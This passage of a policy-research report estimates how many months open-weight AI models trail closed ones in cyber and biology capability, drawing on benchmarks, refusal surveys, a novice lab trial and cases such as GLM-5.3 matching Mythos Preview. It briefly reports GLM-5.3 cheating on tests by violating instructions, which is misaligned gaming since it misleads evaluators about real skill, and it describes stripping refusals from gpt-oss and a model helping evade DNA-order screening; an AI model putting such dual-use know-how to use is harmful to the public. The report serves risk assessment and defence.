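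Kimi K3 was also weaker on long or demanding tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. On a test of building attacks against the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. The two institutes did not give the lag in months, and their overall score for Kimi K3 has a wide interval because it rests on this one benchmark.

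In a later estimate, from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the index as a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The British short tasks cover a wider range of skills, so the difference between four months and six or seven does not show that open models fell further behind between July and October.

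The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks found open models trailing closed ones by about 5.7 months. The researchers measured a task's length by how long it would take a human expert, and found that the length AI could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. An open model could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

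In the same study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours when allowed two million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and 10.5 hours when allowed ten million. At the measured rate of progress, with task length doubling every 5.7 months, that improvement is worth about ten months (5.7 × log₂(10.5/3.1)). An evaluator who gave closed models a larger token allowance than open ones could therefore find a lag longer than any of the cyber estimates for 2026, even if the models were equally capable.

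UK AISI warns that its cyber results do not support conclusions about other capabilities. This is especially true for biology, because a model can practise hacking on a computer and find out within seconds whether an attack worked, whereas a biological experiment takes days and a laboratory. Closed developers may have a larger lead in one field than in the other, and only biology tests can show whether they do.

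### Public and private tests

When a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can train on them, either deliberately or because copies turn up in its training data. It can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test goes up. If developers of open models do more of this than developers of closed ones, public benchmarks will make the gap look smaller than it is.

The independent analysis that found DeepSeek's R1 trailed o1-preview by 4.3 months covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For most of them, it sets thresholds at every five percentage points and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open model doing so. Its roughly 110 measurements give a current lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, so public benchmarks understate the private lag by almost half. The lag was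 smallest around January 2025 on both kinds of benchmark and has grown since.

This finding fits CAISI's results, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on the held-out tests than on most public ones. Epoch AI also cites open models' tendency to do worse on private benchmarks as a reason its four-month estimate may be too low.

The private figure has biases too, and several of them exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, evaluators avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's servers and often rent an open model from another company. That company may run the model with small, hard-to-detect faults that lower its scores. Some private tests are also less private for closed developers. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and testing a closed model on ARC-AGI requires sending the questions to the developer's servers. Evaluators also tend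 to test more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck.

Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of the initial judgements about which measurements to include, and people then reviewed them. The private tests also include all three reasoning benchmarks, so part of the difference between lags of four to six months and eight to ten months may come from the subjects tested rather than from secrecy. Even so, these problems probably don't explain all of it.

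The choice of public index can affect the measured lag even more. scaling01 finds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails the frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, but by 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 is particularly good at, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 regards this index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. A biosecurity planner could learn very little from a one-month lag in everyday coding.

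### Released models and unreleased ones

Almost every estimate dates a closed model from its public release, although the developer usually has it earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had had access to a version since 24 February, according to scaling01. Counting from the earlier date would add six weeks to the lag of any open model that matches it. The earlier date is better for measuring the delay gained by withholding weights, because it is closer to when the developer could have published them.

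Lag estimates leave out some closed models, because Epoch AI includes only models with enough public scores and the leading companies do not always release their best ones, for safety or commercial reasons. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed close to the frontier partly because American companies were holding stronger models back. If so, the published lags are too short, and nobody outside the companies can calculate by how much.

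A backward-looking lag also cannot reflect a recent jump by closed models. When a closed developer makes a large advance, the best open model still matches the same older closed model, so the advance does not change the measured lag. For this reason, UK AISI says its estimate of four to seven months does not predict how soon open models will match the large gains in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

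scaling01 attempted the forecast. Extending the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores, the analysis expects one to reach the estimated score of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's announcement, with a 90% interval of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Moonshot's own faster trend gives 8.6 months. These are extrapolations from a short series of releases, and the score for Mythos Preview is itself a conversion from Anthropic's version of the index. They do suggest that a developer with an unusually strong model could gain more time than the average lag implies.

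Models that run on cheap equipment lag further behind, but perhaps not by much. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. That is faster than Toner's informal estimate of a couple of years, although the benchmark problems described above apply to small models too.

### The estimates side by side

The lags for GLM-5.2 in the table come from the release dates of the closed models that CAISI judged equivalent.

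| Source and date | Open model | Tests | Lag in months | Uncertainty or main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available since 2023 | ECI | 3.5 | 90% interval 1.1–5.3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4 | 6 under the stricter matching rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two held out | About 8 | Small gap in science and mathematics |
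| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine current benchmarks | About 6 | No abstract-reasoning tests |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Provisional ECI | 4.4–5.3 | 6.1 from trend lines |
| Independent analysis, 2026 | Many | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 | Developers can train on the questions |
| Independent analysis, 2026 | Many | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 | Hosting faults may inflate the gap |
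| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 | Few simulated networks |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 | Based on the closest closed model |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 | Mostly tests of building attacks |

A reasonable range for the lag in general ability is four to eight months, with six as the central value. The four-month figure requires a matching rule that favours open models. The eight-month figure relies heavily on hard, practical tasks, which may matter more to an attacker than exam questions do. The lag could be ten months if private tests are the better guide, but the hosting problems make it unwise to plan on that much time. The general estimates all predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November 2026, so the current lag could be shorter or longer than any of them.

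## Biology tests of open and closed models

No one seems to regularly measure the lag between open and closed models in biology, as Epoch AI does for general ability. The UK's AISI has published a lag only for cyber ability, and the general indices mix biology with coding and mathematics. The best evidence comes from a handful of comparisons in which open and closed models answered the same biology questions. They point to a lag of months, much like the general one, but none is precise enough to tell four months from eight.

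### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before releasing the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI modified the larger one as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe making a version that no longer refused requests and training it to be as capable in biology as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could alter an existing model but could not train one as good from scratch.

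They then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, so that refusals would not lower its scores.

OpenAI's own four tests covered practical laboratory know-how, mistakes in written protocols, long answers about the stages of making a biological threat, and troubleshooting. For the troubleshooting test, PhD biologists wrote out procedures that they had used and that nobody could find online. They then introduced mistakes, described the results, and asked for the cause. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, helped run four more tests of knowledge about pathogens, virology and molecular biology.

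| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting | Worse | Significantly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser |

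o3 came out in April 2025, four months before gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests, then, an open model had reached the level of a four-month-old closed one, while on three of OpenAI's four tests it had still not caught up. DeepSeek R1-0528 had appeared only six weeks after o3 and was already just a few points behind. Nobody can turn those points into months without knowing how fast closed models were improving on the same tests.

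Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already openly available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. By the same logic as the delay formula, withholding it would have gained almost nothing, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

The exception was troubleshooting, where even the unaltered gpt-oss did significantly better than its open rivals. A novice whose experiment has failed may need troubleshooting more than any other ability tested. OpenAI's restraint might have caused a real delay in access to that one ability, though nobody knows how long.

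OpenAI was evaluating its own model, but the most obvious bias in the comparison counts against release. The researchers gave the Chinese models no extra biology training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. They may also have understated gpt-oss's absolute capabilities, because their training sets were small and their tools simple. Most of the improvement came from ending refusals and adding a web browser, so an attacker with much less than a million dollars might get a large part of it.

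The choice of o3 as the comparison for gpt-oss is a bigger weakness. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for dangerous biological ability. By August 2025 OpenAI also had ChatGPT agent, which it treated as above the threshold, but the researchers did not compare gpt-oss with that model. They showed that an open model could roughly match a closed model from just before the threshold, but not how far the open model was from the closed frontier.

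The study also gives a reason to doubt that light filtering of training data lengthens the lag. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other sets of biology data. gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI did not cut in this way. Research cited by Bengio and colleagues suggests that removing a subject more thoroughly may work better. But if rivals filter no more heavily than OpenAI did, their open models will probably not be much weaker in biology than in other fields.

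Every model in OpenAI's comparison is now out of date. Newer open-weight models include Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody appears to have published a worst-case biology test of any of them on the scale of OpenAI's.

### GLM-5.2 and the closed models of spring 2026

In August 2026 the AI safety non-profit SaferAI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

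"A few months" is imprecise. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, so if GLM-5.2 was as good as the closed models of about three months before GPT-5.5, it was about five months behind at release. That would be close to CAISI's result for general ability, which put GLM-5.2 level with a closed model six months older.

RAND's tests support the same conclusion but are even less exact. Guerra said in her October 2026 interview that her team had evaluated a few open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to frontier models'. She did not name the models or give any scores, so "comparable" could mean a lag of two months or of ten.

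Open models have improved since GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scores 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Kimi K3, seven points above GLM-5.2 and three below Claude Opus 5. But that index measures performance on economically useful work, and GLM-5.3's biggest gains in Z.ai's own tests were in coding and cybersecurity. Its biology capabilities may have improved much less.

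Closed models may also be improving more slowly in biology than in other areas. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the flagship model that OpenAI released on 17 November. On a virology test where specialists score 21.6%, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better on knowledge of human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in capability. If closed models' scores level off while open models' scores keep rising, the measured lag between them will shrink, even if closed models are pulling ahead in abilities the tests do not cover.

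### How often the models refuse

SaferAI found a much wider gap in refusals than in ability. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

Counting refused questions as wrong answers makes a closed model that refuses often look weaker than it is, so the open model seems closer behind. SecureBio avoids this by leaving refused questions out of its scores. If SaferAI did not correct for refusals in biology, GLM-5.2 was further behind than it appeared.

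A larger survey, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, shows that GLM-5.2 is not unusual. It covers 52 open and closed models, tested on 542 prompts written by specialists. A model should decline 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The most cautious closed models declined almost all of the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model declined fewer than half. Almost every model answered almost all the harmless ones.

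Someone who downloads an open-weight model may therefore get many of these answers without altering it. SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if an equally capable open model is available. The safeguards matter most during the lag before such a model is released.

Closed developers can at least correct their safeguards. In one test, SecureBio asked an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra for help getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had blocked every request throughout.

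Being able to make changes does not always strengthen protection, though. While SecureBio was completing its survey, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, but those of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly steady scores between 6 October and 5 November.

### When open models reached the thresholds of 2025

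Developers' safety decisions provide starting dates for measuring how much time withholding weights buys. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards against biological misuse when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as having "High" biological capability. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

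If open models trail by four to eight months, they should have reached these levels by the following dates.

| Closed model | Developer's decision | After a lag of 4 months | After a lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Stricter biological safeguards, May 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent | Treated as "High", July 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 |

Open models' scores fit these dates loosely. In August 2025 the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests, which put it a little below OpenAI's threshold. By April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was level overall with GPT-5, which came out a month after ChatGPT agent. On CAISI's science tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was even closer to the frontier. By June 2026 GLM-5.2 was a few months behind closed models that had come out about a year after Claude Opus 4.

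An open model therefore probably reached the 2025 level between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and very likely by June 2026. No published biology score seems to establish the month. A developer that withholds a new model today can delay open access only to whatever that model does better than existing open models.

A developer can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, without proof that a novice has succeeded with its help. An open model with the same scores deserves the same suspicion, but the scores are not proof that it can help anyone build a weapon. ChatGPT agent also had a web browser and other tools, which improve results on biology tests. Someone using a downloaded model would have to supply these separately.

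Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models from 2024 were already dangerous. They questioned three, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and report that all three gave accurate guidance for a laboratory procedure that produces a live virus. They also dispute the idea that the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Their examples include a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and they argue that language models can put into words much of what such a project requires.

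If Brent and McKelvey are right, open and closed models became dangerous within months of each other in 2024, and the safeguards of 2025 protected very little. But accurate instructions are only part of what a novice needs. RAND's *Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack* (2024) describes an exercise in which experts played attackers and drew up plans with or without help from earlier language models. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the plans' viability. The exercise tested planning, while Brent and McKelvey looked at laboratory guidance, so both results can be right, but neither involved novices doing the laboratory work.

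### The next threshold: novel weapons

Developers also watch for a higher level of ability, at which a model could help someone make a weapon unlike any known one. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that its model had not reached this level. Even if a closed model had reached it in October 2026, a lag of four to eight months would put the first open equivalent between February and June 2027. If no closed model reaches it until the middle of 2027, the first open equivalent would arrive between October 2027 and February 2028.

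SecureBio found no step change in GPT-6.2 Astra, which is mild evidence that OpenAI had not jumped far ahead by November 2026, though SecureBio's tests do not measure this threshold directly.

The average lag may not apply to this threshold. If a closed model crossed it through an unusually large advance, open models could take longer to follow, as scaling01 forecasts they will in matching Mythos Preview's general ability. Open models could also cross it sooner, because designing a novel agent depends partly on specialised biological design tools, many of which are already open. An open language model that operates those tools well may not need to match the best closed model.

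In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents can already manage the first steps of using biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. They recommend further tests of whether agents can do the design work itself.

GPT-6.2 Astra can rebuild some biological AI tools. SecureBio gave a version without safeguards the papers describing the tools and asked it to reproduce them. It scored between about 78% and 107% across the tasks, beating the published results in some cases. Keeping a tool's weights private will protect it less if an open model gains this ability and the tool's developers have published enough detail about how they made it.

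### Tests that strong models have outgrown

Most of these comparisons use questions with known answers, and many of the questions are now easy for strong models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, using item response theory, the method behind CAISI's scale. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer help distinguish between models, but a set of harder tasks still does. Recent gains have come mainly on those harder tasks.

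Two models can look almost equal on easy tasks even when one is much more capable. Suppose a closed model is 400 points ahead of an open one on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of success on any task are ten times as high. On a task 800 points below the open model's level, the open model succeeds 99.0% of the time and the closed model 99.9%. On a task at the closed model's level, the open model succeeds 9% of the time and the closed model 50%.

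This weakens any general claim that open models are comparable in biology, including Guerra's, unless the claim is based on hard tasks. Ellison and colleagues add that researchers expect the hard tasks to matter most for real-world risk. If open models trail mainly on those tasks, ordinary benchmarks understate the part of the lag that is most useful to defenders.

Harder test questions would still not show whether a person could use a model's answers. In one experiment, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and the tasks involved no laboratory work.

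### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or one that had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks modelled on the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, published an account by one of the people who ran the trial.

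The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their safety filters were off. The trial therefore came close to testing what a novice could do with an open-weight model of the same ability. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show that the models helped or hindered participants.

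The study had too few successes to rule out an effect in either direction. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the difference in success rates from about 9 percentage points worse with a language model to 6 points better. In relative terms, the models might have cut the chance of success by almost four fifths or nearly tripled it. One more success in the group with language models would have made the two groups almost equal.

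The trial is evidence against a very large effect. If access to a model had raised the success rate to 25%, about 19 people in the group with access should have finished the sequence, but only four did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also concludes that the models probably did not have a large effect, and that measuring a smaller one would require a bigger sample.

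A moderate effect was hard to detect in the core sequence because participants had to succeed at every task. Suppose a novice has an independent 40% chance at each of three tasks. The chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or about 6%. If a model raises each chance to 50%, the chance of completing all three roughly doubles, to 12.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of significance, researchers would need roughly 360 people in each group, almost five times as many as Active Site had.

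Active Site could compare the groups more precisely on single tasks, where success rates were closer to 50%. But success at one task is weaker evidence that someone could complete the whole process.

About 94% of all participants failed to complete the sequence. Active Site attributes this to the difficulty of the tasks, the short time and the participants' lack of experience. An attacker might have more than eight weeks or some prior training, and the trial tested neither case. It shows that models with strong benchmark scores in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks.

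Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' exchanges with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial a poor guide to later models. A more accurate model, open or closed, could raise novices' chances if they failed partly because of bad advice, though it would not help much if they failed only because they lacked manual skill.

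The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. With a lag of four to eight months, open models were reaching the level of the tested models at about the time the results came out. A government that waits for a laboratory trial of each new closed model before preparing could therefore lose most or all of the delay gained by withholding the weights.

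## Past cases in which a developer held back a model

In a few past cases, a developer held back a model and someone else later published a comparable one. We know the dates, so we can measure how long the capability stayed out of open release. We can also see who published the comparable model and what people did in the meantime.

### GPT-2 and the two graduates

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019. It published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August while it watched for misuse.

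Outsiders reproduced the full model at least twice that summer. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had done so, then decided not to publish after talking to OpenAI. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Leahy had planned to publish on 1 July, so his decision accounted for about seven weeks of the six months that he and OpenAI kept a full-size model out of open release. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

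While OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2 model, it built a detector that recognised GPT-2's text about 95% of the time, which it did not consider accurate enough to rely on alone. The case is a weak guide to the present, since two graduates could replicate GPT-2 but could not afford to train a frontier model today. The feared harm also did not appear after OpenAI published the model, so the delay may have prevented very little.

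### o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold the weights of o1-preview, the reasoning model it released as a service in September 2024. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In its safety report, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for biological and similar weapons because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI's rules allowed it to sell a medium-risk model.

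OpenAI withheld o1's weights, but on 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which Epoch AI described as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. That was 4.3 months after OpenAI released o1-preview, but only six and a half weeks after it released the full version of o1 in December. DeepSeek had put a preview of its reasoning model online in November and promised to publish the weights.

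Nobody seems to have organised an effort to prepare for open reasoning models in those months. OpenAI was protecting a product, and nobody had agreed on a danger that defenders should use the time to reduce. Withholding weights for commercial reasons can delay a dangerous capability as long as withholding them for safety, but the delay does little good if no one uses it to prepare.

### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

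When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it planned to use the time before rivals released comparable models. It withheld the weights, as it does for all its models, and also kept the service from the general public. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say a main reason was the model's skill at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants. They were most worried by its ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and then combine those components into a complete attack.

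Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software use a model it had held back from general release, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, predicts that many companies will soon have models as capable, and concedes that no company, including Anthropic, has safeguards strong enough for a general release.

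A closed rival caught up within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI also kept GPT-5.5's weights private, so the public would get the weights of a comparable model only if another developer released them.

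On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few closed-model companies.

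### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. CAISI also found that the model could fully automate exploits at a level similar to Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The tests used ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

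In a second test, Anthropic measured how often models could take full control of a program's execution on 100 randomly chosen tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 6% and GLM-5.3 on 4%, while Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Four successes are too few to measure GLM-5.3's ability precisely, but they suggest that Z.ai made a real advance in the two months since GLM-5.2.

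Anthropic is a commercial rival of Z.ai and was preparing to go public when it published these results. Tom's Hardware speculates that closed developers have turned against open weights because they are losing customers to cheaper models. A finding that GLM-5.3 is dangerous serves Anthropic's commercial interest. But Anthropic also conceded that a free model nearly equals one it considered too powerful to sell widely, which is bad publicity for the company. CAISI, which has no product to sell, reached a similar conclusion first, though it has its own reasons to scrutinise Chinese models.

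There is also some doubt about what a successful attempt means, because a count of successes can overstate a model's skill if testers do not check how it got them. Irregular, a security testing company, found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks but violated instructions in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

### Five months, or six to seven?

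If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, the gap was a little under five months, from 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, or just over four months if measured to its announcement. On Epoch AI's cyber index, however, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

The whole gap between Epoch's result and Anthropic's could come from using different dates. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and counting from then makes the interval six months. Alternatively, Epoch may have counted back from October, since it published its estimate on 16 October. Six to seven months before that is mid-March to mid-April, which includes the announcement of Mythos Preview, so in that case the two results agree.

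If Epoch counted back from August instead, GLM-5.3 was only as good as the closed models of about February, such as Opus 4.6. That would conflict with the exploit-writing tests, a couple of which show it closely matching Mythos Preview. The most likely reason would be that Epoch's index combines about fifteen benchmarks, so GLM-5.3 could have caught up at writing exploits and still trail in other skills.

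Z.ai's own figures show that the best closed models had improved further by August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. On another exploit test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The ExploitBench percentages are much higher than Anthropic's because, as Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains, Z.ai gives credit for each capability the model achieves on a task, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

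Withholding Mythos Preview delayed open access to its abilities by five to six months, depending on when Anthropic could first have published the weights.

Limiting access to Mythos Preview as well as withholding its weights did not produce an unusually long delay. Z.ai matched the model about as fast as DeepSeek had matched o1-preview, even though Z.ai had little chance to collect Mythos Preview's answers. It could still have trained on answers from GPT-5.5, so distillation may partly explain its speed.

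### What defenders fixed in the interval

The Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by 22 May. Anthropic gives no total for how many they fixed. The best single figure is from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

There are better records for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and three sources allow a rough comparison over time: Anthropic's May update, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) from early June, and a later audit by the security company VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity wrote when Project Glasswing was nearly five months old, around the time Z.ai published its weights.

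| Source | Flaws counted | Found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | High or critical | 6,202 (the model's estimate) | 530 | 75 |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 7 June | All disclosed flaws | Not given | 1,596 | 97 |
| Garrity, about five months in | All findings | 26,153 | About 2,545 | 202 or 421 |

The last row has two figures for fixes because Anthropic's public ledger lists 202, while its dashboard gives 421. Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Even the higher one is about 17% of the flaws reported and under 2% of those found.

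In May Anthropic attributed the low number of fixes partly to the software industry's custom of allowing 90 days before a flaw is made public, and it expected many more patches soon. By 20 August the 90 days had passed for every flaw it had reported when it said this. The number of fixes had risen about fourfold since the early counts, if the dashboard is right, but most reported flaws were still open.

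Repairs could go only as fast as people could confirm each flaw, write to the maintainers, and design and test a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so the typical time will be longer. At a rate of 421 fixes in roughly 20 weeks, fixing the 2,096 flaws that the ledger lists as reported but not confirmed fixed would take well over another year.

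The security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its claims, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos rested more on the model's ability to exploit flaws, which his objection does not address.

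The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers agreed for only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, found one real vulnerability among five reports from Mythos. Independent reviewers confirmed 90.6% of a larger sample of 1,752 reports as genuine flaws, though they too lowered many severity ratings.

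Companies that own their code can patch flaws much faster. Customers of an Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, so they did not need access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic seems to have learned from this, as *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the repaired software to users.

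Z.ai also used its own two-week delay to alert affected organisations before publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. It reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Anthropic gave about two weeks as the average time for patching one serious flaw, so most maintainers could not have finished before the release.

A security fix also protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers find the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

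### What carries over to biology

The open equivalent arrived after about six months for GPT-2, four for o1-preview and five to six for Mythos Preview. These intervals are close to the general lag of four to eight months, even though the developers' motives and the models' abilities were very different. It is reasonable to expect a similar interval for a biological capability that comes from general progress in language models. But these are well-known cases in which a rival caught up and chose to publish, so they probably leave out longer delays. Developers can also train on quick feedback in hacking, which is not available in biology.

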